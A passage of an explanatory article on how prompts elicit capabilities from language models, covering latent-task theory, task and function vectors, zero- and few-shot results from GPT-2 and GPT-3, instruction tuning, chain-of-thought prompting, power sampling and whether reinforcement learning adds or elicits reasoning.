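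The most likely task is profession, and the ambiguity is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A perfectly trained model gives "a physicist" a probability of 0.52, which is 0.28 less than if the task were certain to be profession. For "German" the gap is 0.24. Both gaps are within the limit of 0.4, which a gap would reach only if the response were certain under the most likely task and impossible under all the others, or the reverse.

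The prompt can also begin with three examples: "Nikola Tesla was inventor; Isaac Newton was mathematician; Marie Curie was chemist;". If each example is five times as probable under the profession task as under either of the other tasks, each one multiplies the weight of profession by five. Rescaling the weights to add up to one then gives the new posterior.

| Examples | Profession | Nationality | Character | Ambiguity | Probability of "a physicist" |
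|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.882 | 0.088 | 0.029 | 0.118 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.974 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.80 |

An instruction can shift the posterior in the same way without any examples. If the words "State each person's profession" are much more common in documents that go on to list professions, including them in a zero-shot prompt raises the posterior probability of that task. The bound treats both instructions and examples as text that is more probable under some tasks than others.

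Examples don't always help, though. Jiao and colleagues' Theorem 17 multiplies the ambiguity term by a factor for each example, so the guarantee improves with more examples only if this factor is below one. The factor grows with the ambiguity of the examples and with c, the ratio between the frequencies of the most and least common latent tasks. If the question has an ambiguity of 0.4 and each example 0.1, the factor is about 0.19 × c, assuming that earlier examples have no other effect on later text. When c is 3, each example nearly halves the ambiguity term. When c is 10, the factor is above one and the guarantee is worthless. Jiao and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis for implying that examples always reduce ambiguity, which experiments often contradict. They say it went wrong by ignoring how much more common some tasks are than others.

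The assumption about earlier examples also matters. If they can change the log-probability of a later token by as much as 0.001, even once the task is known, the factor grows about 60-fold for a context of 2,048 tokens. The theorem therefore gives a reason why examples can help, but would be hard to use to predict how many a real prompt needs.

### The likeliest task may be the wrong one

Theorem 12 compares the model with the most likely task, which may not be the one the user has in mind. If a user types "Albert Einstein was" and wants a nationality, "German" should have a probability of 0.85, but the model gives it 0.29. Adding the three examples above makes the prompt excellent by the theorem's measure, because the ambiguity falls almost to zero. But it also lowers the probability of "German" to 0.05, which makes the prompt useless for this user.

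A better prompt can be more ambiguous. Suppose the user adds a nationality example that is only twice as probable under nationality as under the other tasks. The weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08. The ambiguity rises from 0.40 to 0.54, although the prompt now gives more weight to the task the user wants. Theorem 17 doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every example has the same most likely task as the question. This gap matters because correcting a wrong default is one of the main reasons to put examples in a prompt.

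The pretraining term has a different problem. For a vocabulary of |V| tokens, a maximum length of n tokens, a response of r tokens and N training documents, Jiao and colleagues bound it by a constant times

|V|ⁿ⁺² × r / (N × n)^¼

plus a smaller term. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bound above 1 provides no information. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 and documents of only ten tokens, and ignoring the constant, getting the bound for a one-token response down to 1 would take about 10²²⁶ tokens of training text. PaLM's training data had fewer than 10¹². Even a language with two tokens would need about 280 trillion. The proof also uses a single-layer transformer wide enough to memorise the right probabilities for every possible text, which is nothing like how real models are built.

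Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, handle this part more cautiously. They leave the size of the pretraining error unspecified and add a term for training that stops short of the optimum. They also note that a low average loss doesn't guarantee a small error on every prompt, which is the same gap as in the GPT-2 argument. The ambiguity term is sound and easy to interpret, but the theory gives almost no information about how large the pretraining error is for a real model.

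### When the prompt leaves out what the model needs

If two people type the same prompt but want different things, the model has to assign the same probabilities to its possible responses for both of them. Mguni, Ma and Wang prove in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (2026) that this leaves an error that no amount of data, training or scaling can remove.

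In one example, a patient reports pain to a language model that recommends treatment. The true severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. Every patient with a severity between 0.3 and 0.4 reports a 4, so the model's best option is to assume a severity of 0.35 for all of them.

Mguni and colleagues assume that the ideal prediction is a bell curve centred on the true severity, with variance σ². The penalty for centring it elsewhere is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For two bell curves with the same variance, it equals the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². Within an interval of width 0.1, the average squared distance from the midpoint is 0.1²/12, or 1/1200. The average penalty is therefore at least 1/(2400σ²), however good the model is.

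Whether that matters depends on σ. If σ is 0.1, knowing the patient's true severity still leaves a good deal of uncertainty about the right treatment, and the unavoidable penalty is only 0.04. If σ is 0.01, the penalty is 4.2. This penalty comes from the ten-point scale, not from language in general. A patient who could meaningfully report "0.37" would cut it by a factor of 100.

The general theorem considers K equally likely tasks that are so different that no single response distribution can serve any two of them with an average penalty below δ. If at most B bits of information about the task reach the part of the system that answers, the average penalty on these tasks is at least

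δ × (1 − (B + 1) / log₂ K)

when this is positive. With 1,024 tasks, a prompt would need ten bits to identify one exactly. A prompt that conveys four bits leaves an average penalty of at least δ × (1 − 5/10), or half of δ.

Mguni and colleagues conclude that language models can't be universal problem solvers through prompting alone. This is correct, but less limiting than it may sound, because their theorem holds fixed the way people write prompts. A single token from a vocabulary of 50,257 can carry up to 15.6 bits, so even a short sentence can distinguish far more than 1,024 tasks. Prompts often fail to convey the task because people leave things out, and a model can get more information by asking the user a question. Mguni and colleagues suggest adding images or external memory, though these help only if the system's processing preserves the extra information.

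### Finding the task inside the network

The theory so far concerns what an ideal predictor would do. Other researchers have looked inside trained models for a representation of the task. At each layer, a transformer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the prompt. If the model infers the task before applying it, one of these vectors might represent the task in a form that researchers can transfer to another prompt.

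Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tried to isolate the task that a prompt's examples convey, using base models with between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters. One of their prompts is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model can correctly complete with "Yellow". They first ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy question, such as "Plum →", and saved the vector for the last arrow at an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's vector at that layer with the saved one. The later layers could use the saved vector and the new question, but had no access to the examples.

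Across 18 simple tasks, including translation, plurals and capitals, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with the examples in the prompt. Without the saved vector, accuracy was only 10–20%. Hendel and colleagues also inserted the vector for one task into a prompt with examples of another:

| Task in the examples | Accuracy on it, normally | Task in the inserted vector | Accuracy on it, after insertion |
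|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | 92% | Convert to upper case | 77% |
| Last item in a list | 95% | First item in a list | 78% |
| Present to past tense | 96% | Present tense to "-ing" form | 95% |

The models mostly performed the inserted task and ignored the examples in the prompt. When Hendel and colleagues converted a vector for French-to-English translation into word probabilities, "English" was among the top ten tokens, although the word didn't appear in the prompt.

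In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced the task to particular attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. They gave a model examples with the answers shuffled, so that the task was hard to infer. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, they picked the ten heads with the largest effect and added up their average outputs on a task to get what they call a function vector.

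Adding this vector about a third of the way through the network often made the model perform the task with no examples. These are the average accuracies over six tasks:

| Base model | Question alone | With function vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples with function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
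| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples, so the figures measure how much of that ability the vector recovers. On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2.

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never continues "When I think of x, I usually" with the opposite of x, but with the antonym vector added, it did so 61.1% of the time. It gave antonyms 52.7% of the time even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". Adding the vector in the last layers had much less effect. This suggests that the vector triggers later computation rather than containing the answer.

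These experiments support the idea that models form a compact representation of the task and then apply it. The evidence is stronger than a correlation because the researchers changed the vector and saw the output change. But the experiments don't show that the vector encodes the probabilities of several latent tasks, as the Bayesian account might suggest. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) offers the simpler conjecture that a task vector is a weighted combination of the examples and works like one representative example.

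These results also have limits. Hendel and colleagues used only tasks with one-token answers, and they warn that more complex tasks may not fit in a single vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) trained small transformers from scratch and found that task vectors emerged only with certain input formats and enough model capacity. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors tend to work only when taken from particular tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. Attempts in the same paper to use them for zero-shot performance on Gemma 3, a newer family of Google models, failed.

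Both teams took their vectors from prompts with examples and inserted them into prompts without any. They called the second kind of prompt zero-shot, but the information about the task still came from examples. The results therefore don't show that a written instruction such as "Translate into French" produces the same vector.

### Instructions that shouldn't work

Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested models on judging whether one sentence implies another, and found that irrelevant and misleading prompts often worked as well as sensible ones. They used many differently worded prompts, including a misleading one that asked whether the text was sports news. If a prompt works by identifying the task, misleading prompts should have made the models perform worse.

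This result is hard to explain if models follow instructions the way people do. The latent-task account explains it more easily, because it treats the instruction as only part of the evidence about the task. Two sentences set out as a premise and a possible conclusion may be enough to indicate the task. Suppose they make the right task 50 times as probable as the sports task. If the misleading question then makes the sports task ten times as probable relative to the right one, the right task is still five times as probable. In many of Webson and Pavlick's tests, the models also had labelled examples to learn from, which could identify the task regardless of the instruction. The examples can't be the whole explanation, since instruction-tuned models often did well with bad prompts and no examples.

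Later studies found something similar for the examples in a prompt. Wies and colleagues cite work by Min and colleagues (2022) in which giving the examples random answers barely reduced accuracy. They take this as evidence that examples identify a task more than they teach it. A prompt with random answers can still show what the questions are about and which answers are allowed.

But this depends on the task. In Todd and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the answers cut accuracy to between 32.5% and 52.3% on questions that the models had all answered correctly with proper examples. Choosing only those questions exaggerates the fall, but the fall is still too large to dismiss. The tasks included antonyms, plurals and translation, and a model can infer little about which of these the user wants from a list of English words paired with unrelated words. PaLM's translations also collapsed when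 the prompt used language codes instead of language names, so the wording of an instruction can be decisive when nothing else in the prompt identifies the task.

The account can explain a bad instruction's effect whether or not it does harm. One could say that the rest of the prompt identified the task if the instruction does no harm, and that it failed to if the instruction does. Neither result counts against the account without a separate measure of how common the latent tasks are and how strongly each part of a prompt points to them.

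The theory makes a riskier prediction about tasks that are absent from the training data. If prompts only select among tasks a model has already learned, the model should fail at new tasks, as models trained on GINC did. GPT-3 looks like a counterexample, because it could solve some made-up word puzzles that Brown and colleagues thought it was probably learning from scratch. Xie and colleagues suggest a way around this, which is that a model might combine familiar content with general operations, such as copying or reordering, in combinations that never occurred in training. Unscrambling the letters of a word could be an example. But then prompts can select from a much larger set of tasks than the training data contains, and the theory doesn't specify the limits of that larger set.

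## What prompting achieves before and after fine-tuning

A model can do a task badly even when the prompt explains it clearly. GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020 were the first models tested broadly with prompting alone. Both are base models, so their scores reflect only next-token training. Most models that people have prompted since then had some fine-tuning first, so it is harder to tell what the fine-tuning contributed.

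### GPT-2, task by task

Radford and colleagues trained four models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and "GPT-2" usually means the largest. In the table, F1, ROUGE and BLEU all measure overlap with a reference text on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 is used for answers, ROUGE for summaries and BLEU for translations.

| Task | Solved examples in the prompt | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
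| Questions about a document (CoQA) | Only earlier turns of the conversation | 55 F1 | 89 for people |
| News summaries | None | 21.40 ROUGE | 20.98 for three random sentences, 31.55 for the first three |
| English to French | Yes | 5 BLEU | Slightly more for word-by-word substitution |
| French to English | Yes | 11.5 BLEU | 33.5 for the best system that learned without translated text |
| Trivia (Natural Questions) | Yes | 4.1% | 30–50% for systems that look up documents |
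| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | None | 63.2% | 59.2% for the previous best |

GPT-2's most impressive result was in reading comprehension. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers from the dataset, without training on any of them itself. But it often used simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document.

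GPT-2's summaries show that a prompt can steer a model toward a task without making the output useful. Radford and colleagues had GPT-2 generate 100 tokens after the cue "TL;DR:" and kept the first three sentences. Removing the cue lowered the score from 21.40 to 15.03, so the cue clearly changed what the model was doing. But three sentences picked at random from the article scored almost as well as GPT-2's summaries, which often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash.

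In the few-shot translation tests, GPT-2 did much better into English than into French, as one would expect, since its training data contained only about 10 megabytes of French. That is roughly 500 times less than researchers normally used to train systems that learn to translate without translated text. On trivia questions, a program that always gives the most common answer for each type of question ("who", "where" and so on) scores 1.0%, and the smallest of the four models did no better. But GPT-2's probabilities were a good guide to its accuracy. It got 63.1% right on the 1% of questions where it was most confident.

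Scores generally rose with model size. On LAMBADA, the four GPT-2 models scored 46.0%, 55.5%, 60.1% and 63.2%, from smallest to largest. About ten points of the largest model's score came from the block on common words described earlier. Radford and colleagues concluded that GPT-2's zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able" for practical purposes.

### GPT-3 with no examples, one example and many

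GPT-3 has a similar design to GPT-2 but over 100 times as many parameters (175 billion). Brown and colleagues tested it zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot. The scores are percentages unless the table gives another measure.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Best ending for a story or instructions (HellaSwag) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
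| School science (ARC Challenge) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 |
| Questions about a document (CoQA, F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Trivia (Natural Questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| Trivia (WebQuestions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Romanian to English (BLEU) | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 |

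A single example almost doubled GPT-3's score for translating Romanian into English, and 63 more added less than one point. One sentence pair is too little to learn Romanian from, so GPT-3 must already have been able to translate at close to its few-shot level, and the zero-shot prompt failed to bring that ability out. Brown and colleagues explain the gain from examples on WebQuestions in a similar way. They suspect that the questions or the style of the answers were unlike GPT-3's training text. Examples made little difference on HellaSwag and ARC, where the model only has to compare the probabilities of a few given answers.

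Both teams checked how much of their test material was in the training data and concluded that the overlap had only a small effect on most scores.

Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster. Examples can even lower a small model's accuracy. On LAMBADA, a fill-in-the-blank format with examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised the largest model's by 10. Accuracy rose smoothly with size on trivia but unevenly on arithmetic, where few-shot accuracy jumped between the models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

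Scores on some tasks barely improved. ANLI is a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Every model smaller than the full GPT-3 scored about 33%, the same as guessing, even with examples in the prompt. With examples, the full model closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best fine-tuned system on the hardest round. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 examples, while guessing would get 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings, and none worked well. A fine-tuned BERT-Large, which is several hundred times smaller, scored 69.6%.

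"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) noted that GPT-3's weak results clustered in tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. This could mean that next-token training hadn't given GPT-3 the ability to make such comparisons, or that the prompts hadn't elicited it. Instruction-tuning experiments the following year pointed towards the second explanation.

### FLAN and T0

Wei and colleagues made FLAN by instruction-tuning a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. They wrote ten templates, mostly instructions in ordinary English, for each of their 62 datasets, and fine-tuned the model on a mixture of the formatted examples. Before testing on any dataset, they left its whole cluster of related datasets out of the fine-tuning.

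Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. On ANLI it beat few-shot GPT-3 by a large margin, although its instruction tuning had included no inference tasks. It is hard to see how practice at translation and sentiment labelling could have taught it what it means for one sentence to imply another. More probably, the base model had learned much of what it needed from ordinary text, and instruction tuning made this usable. The comparison is slightly generous to FLAN, because the count of 20 uses whichever template did best on separate labelled data. (GPT-3's prompts had also been through some hand-tuning.)

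Wei and colleagues tested whether the instructions mattered or whether training on many tasks was enough. They fine-tuned one version of the model on inputs and outputs alone, such as "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court.", and another with only the task and dataset names added before each input. Both did much worse on unseen tasks than the version trained with instructions.

Instruction tuning didn't help on every task or at every model size. On seven tests of commonsense and pronoun resolution that mostly amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph, FLAN beat its base model on only three. Wei and colleagues argue that these tasks are already next-token prediction, so an instruction adds nothing. Tuning improved performance on unseen tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but reduced it for models with 8 billion or fewer, perhaps because learning the training tasks used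 up their capacity.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* contradicts that last result. Its model, T0, has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size, and matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from four types of task left out of its fine-tuning. Even a version with 3 billion parameters improved. The T0 team asked 36 contributors for varied prompts and reported the median score over all the prompts for each dataset, so their result doesn't depend on a lucky wording. GPT-3's published scores come from one prompt per dataset. When the team tried ten prompts on GPT-3 for a simpler inference test called RTE, nine were about as accurate as guessing.

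T0 scored lower than GPT-3 on two tests, one of which was HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. Removing the instructions from the prompts raised T0's median HellaSwag score from 33.7% to 57.9%, which supports Wei and colleagues' point about redundant instructions.

The T0 team suggest that their smaller models benefited when Wei and colleagues' did not because T0's prompts were more varied and its design was different. T0 is an encoder-decoder, in which one network reads the whole input and a second writes the output. It was first trained to restore short spans missing from a text and then, more briefly, to predict the next token. Its results are therefore not evidence about what next-token prediction alone can achieve.

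### The best design before fine-tuning is not the best one after

*What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* compared designs by training models from scratch on 168 billion tokens of web text with roughly equal computation. It then tested the models zero-shot on two collections of tasks, before and after fine-tuning them on T0's data.

A causal decoder is the ordinary autoregressive transformer, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. In a non-causal decoder, the tokens of the prompt can also draw on later tokens in the prompt. These are the average accuracies before fine-tuning:

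| Design | T0-style prompts | GPT-3-style prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | 42.4% | 44.2% |
| Non-causal decoder | 41.8% | 43.5% |
| Encoder-decoder | 41.7% | 39.9% |
| Guessing | 41.7% | 32.9% |

Before fine-tuning, the causal decoder did best on both sets of tasks. After fine-tuning, the best model was an encoder-decoder trained to restore missing spans. The encoder-decoders had about twice as many parameters as the decoders, which could have explained this result. But a causal decoder trained to restore spans for the last 51 billion tokens of its pretraining also did well after fine-tuning, clearly beating a decoder of the same size trained for the same number of tokens on next-token prediction alone. So the training objective matters as well as the size, and a model's zero-shot scores after fine-tuning are a poor guide to how well its original training prepared it for prompting.

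In the T0-style column, none of these models did noticeably better than guessing before fine-tuning. T0's prompts explain the task as one would to a person, while GPT-3's are written to make the task look like ordinary text to continue. On the tasks that both collections include, every model did better with the GPT-3 prompt than with the average T0 prompt, and the difference was largest for causal decoders without fine-tuning. The difference between the two columns also reflects the choice of tasks, since the GPT-3 collection has extra ones, such as LAMBADA, that suit causal decoders especially well. The models had about 5 billion parameters (11 billion for the encoder-decoder), and a larger base model might follow an explanation better.

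### "Let's think step by step"

The best-known zero-shot prompt is "Let's think step by step". In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added it after a question and let the model write out its working. They then appended that working to the prompt, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and ran the model again to get the answer. They tested this method on MultiArith and GSM8K, two collections of school maths word problems, most of which take several steps.

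| Model and prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| text-davinci-002, eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| text-davinci-002, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| text-davinci-002, eight examples with working | 93.0% | 48.7% |
| PaLM, question alone | 25.5% | 12.5% |
| PaLM, "Let's think step by step" | 66.1% | 43.0% |

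Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt improved text-davinci-002's performance far more than adding eight solved examples that gave only the answers. The prompt is zero-shot in that it contains no examples, but text-davinci-002 is an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, and its fine-tuning may have included worked solutions. If so, the phrase could have been triggering behaviour that OpenAI had trained into the model.

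The last two rows are strong evidence that the effect doesn't require instruction tuning. PaLM was a base model when Kojima and colleagues tested it, and adding "Let's think step by step" improved its GSM8K score about as much as it improved the instruction-tuned model's. A plausible explanation is that writers on the web who say they will go through something step by step usually do, and the model predicts each step from text that includes the steps it has already written.

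Some of the gains were not improvements in reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the phrase seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But 12.7% is far below guessing, which suggests that the testers were failing to extract usable answers. When they prompted for the answer with just "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without the phrase. With the same change, the phrase still raised accuracy on GSM8K from 12.5% to 40.5%.

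For current instruction-tuned models, the phrase no longer helps much on problems of this kind. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 20 models. For the five OpenAI models and the four open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, it changed GSM8K scores by at most 2.1 points in either direction, from baselines of 77–89%. These models probably write out their working with or without the phrase.

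On other tests the phrase changed scores a lot, with no clear pattern. It lowered GPT-4.1's score on a set of algebra problems from 80.3% to 67.7% and raised its score on a set of science questions from 79.4% to 87.2%. On the same science questions, the score of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters fell from 85.4% to 32.8%. The scoring method probably explains much of that drop, since thinking first is unlikely to make a model lose so much knowledge. The testers' program took the first text in the output that looked like a valid answer, and a longer response gives it more chances to pick the wrong letter.

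### Recent base models

Research on prompting base models has revived since 2025, mainly because of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and the weights are adjusted to make successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek showed that this could work on a base model without instruction tuning first. Other researchers then wanted to know what the base models could already do before this training.

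Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 maths questions without a template and checked whether each response tried to answer the question or only continued the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time, while DeepSeek's largest base model did so least often. Both the DeepSeek model and Meta's Llama tried to answer more often when the question was placed in a template describing a conversation between a user and an assistant.

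The two Qwen2.5-Math models also got more answers right that way. These are their average accuracies on five maths tests:

| Prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Four solved examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek's conversation template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's own chat template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

GPT-3, by contrast, usually did better with examples. Liu and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included question-and-answer pairs of the kind used for chat models. They suspect that Alibaba joined each question and its answer into continuous text, which would have taught the model to follow a bare question with a solution. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) similarly attributes the Qwen2.5 base models' ability to follow instructions to the large amount of synthetic text in their pretraining, and warns that these models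 may not represent base models in general.

Qwen2.5 is a "base" model because nobody fine-tuned it after pretraining. But it is weak evidence on the original question about GPT-2, which was what a model can learn from text that people wrote for other reasons. Some of its maths scores may also be too high because test questions leaked into its training data. The DeepSeek model, which Liu and colleagues call "nearly pure", is better evidence. With a suitable template, it too could solve maths problems before any reinforcement learning.

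### Sampling whole answers instead of single tokens

A base model's score also depends on the method used to sample its answers. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed this method without extra training or a program to check answers. They report that base models then reasoned about as well in a single attempt as models trained with a leading reinforcement-learning method, and sometimes better.

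Their method favours responses that the model considers probable as a whole. If p(x) is the probability of a complete response x, they sample from a distribution proportional to p(x)^α, where α is greater than 1. This sounds like lowering the temperature, but temperature acts on one token at a time. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 60% and leads to four equally likely continuations, so each full response has a probability of 15%. The second has a probability of 40% and leads to only one continuation. (The figures are invented.)

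| Opening | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 1/4 | Whole responses, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, four continuations | 60% | 84% | 7% |
| Second, one continuation | 40% | 16% | 93% |

Low temperature weights the two openings by 0.6⁴ and 0.4⁴, which makes the first even more likely. The whole-response method weights them by 4 × 0.15⁴ (about 0.002) and 0.4⁴ (about 0.026), which makes the second more likely. It reduces the chance of choosing an opening that is likely at first but leaves the probability spread over several continuations.

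Computing this distribution exactly would mean going through every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard statistical technique. The program writes a draft, picks a place in it, rewrites everything after that place, and keeps either the old version or the new one by a rule that favours more probable text. It repeats this many times, which is slow. *Power-SMC* (2026) approximates the same distribution by building many responses in parallel. It runs 7 to 40 times faster than Karan and Du's method and matched or beat it in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by concentrating the rewriting on places where the model's prediction of the next token is uncertain.

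The gains seem to shrink on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tried Karan and Du's method on Qwen3-4B-Base with problems from the AIME, a demanding American school competition. On the 2025 problems, accuracy rose from 9.6% with standard sampling to 13.8%, or ten more correct answers out of 240, but taking the most probable token each time scored 13.3%. On 90 problems from earlier years, the method scored 10.0%, the same as standard sampling. It also made the model more likely to get stuck repeating itself, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. This test of one small model doesn't refute the original result, but it shows that probable text doesn't always contain correct reasoning.

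### Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring it out?

Karan and Du's work is part of a larger dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches base models new ways to reason. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) describes growing evidence that it teaches them no fundamentally new reasoning, and mainly makes them produce good lines of reasoning to which they already assigned high probability. If so, the reasoning ability comes from next-token training, and reinforcement learning brings it out, much as a good prompt does.

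Liu and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that DeepSeek's base model already stopped and corrected itself mid-solution, writing things like "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Many researchers had been excited to see this behaviour in the reinforcement-trained model, where it seemed to be a new skill. The trained model corrects itself more often, but Liu and colleagues found that its self-correction didn't necessarily go with higher accuracy.

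The template results suggest another reason for caution about the gains from training. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math model scores 7.9% with DeepSeek's template and 33.1% with the question alone. If a developer trains it with that template, the first 25 points of improvement only recover the accuracy lost by using the template. A fair measure of what training adds has to use the base model's score with its best prompt as the baseline.

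Even so, training can produce large gains. Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with Qwen's own template, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.7% to 43.3%. Anyone who holds the elicitation view has to explain this gain. *Power-SMC* states that the responses a trained model prefers "already had nonzero probability" in the base model. This is true but proves very little, since softmax gives every possible text a nonzero probability.

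A more useful test is how often the base model succeeds in a realistic number of attempts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10% of 120 AIME problems on an average attempt, but 30% of them at least once in 16 attempts. For the extra 20%, the base model could produce a right answer but could not reliably choose it. Reinforcement learning depends on such occasional successes, because a model receives no reward for a problem it never solves.

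But many small improvements can add up to something the base model would never do in practice. Suppose a solution requires 20 good decisions in a row, and the base model makes each one with probability 0.3. It will find the whole solution about once in 30 billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises each probability to 0.9, the model will succeed 12% of the time. This training can be described correctly as either bringing out an existing ability, since the base model could already make each decision, or creating a new one, since the base model had almost no chance of making all 20 in a row.

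The elicitation side is right that one ordinary sample greatly understates what a base model can do. But it hasn't shown that reinforcement learning adds nothing, and the AIME results are evidence against the claim that better sampling can generally replace it. Most of this evidence comes from small models doing maths, and it is still unclear how far it applies to the strongest current systems, which have had far more reinforcement learning.

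### Prompted models against fine-tuned ones

People with a particular task can either prompt a large model or fine-tune a smaller one. In 2020, prompting a base model was already competitive with fine-tuning on some tasks. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, while a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters scored 50.1%. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that includes WiC, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task, slightly better than a fine-tuned BERT-Large at 69.0 but well short of the best fine-tuned system at 89.0.

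Recent comparisons of prompts with and without examples use instruction-tuned models for both, so "zero-shot" means only that the prompt has no examples. For these models, examples seem to add less than they did for GPT-3. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on six sets of questions. The model averaged 74.5% zero-shot and between 76.9% and 77.8% with 100 to 300 examples in the prompt. Examples helped most in elementary maths, adding 4 to 8 points, but the zero-shot prompt did best on yes-or-no questions about a passage, at 90.0%. Each set had only 200 questions, so differences of a few points on any one set could easily be chance.

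Fine-tuning a small model can still be worthwhile when the training data closely match the task. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters to grade other models' responses from 1 to 5 in English, Spanish and Basque. They measured agreement with the reference grades as a correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Models with 8 billion parameters | English | Spanish | Basque |
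|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned on all three languages | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

After fine-tuning, the small models performed about as well as much larger commercial ones. But the test was very similar to the training data, because GPT-4o had written the responses in both by the same procedure, which asked it for responses deserving each grade. The small models may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's idea of a poor response. On a second benchmark, graded by people, large models that were only prompted did better than the fine-tuned small ones. Fine-tuning on the GPT-4o data still helped the small models there, but it could make the large ones worse.

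## How performance depends on what the training data contained

A model can get a prompted task right because it has learned a general method, or because its training text contained so many similar cases that it needs little more than recall. A single score can't distinguish these two cases. If a test has only small sums, a model that has memorised small sums will do as well as one that can add any two numbers. Researchers have therefore compared scores on common and rare material, and found large differences in the models of 2022 to 2024. Newer systems solve many problems whose answers nobody had published, which is hard to explain by recall alone.

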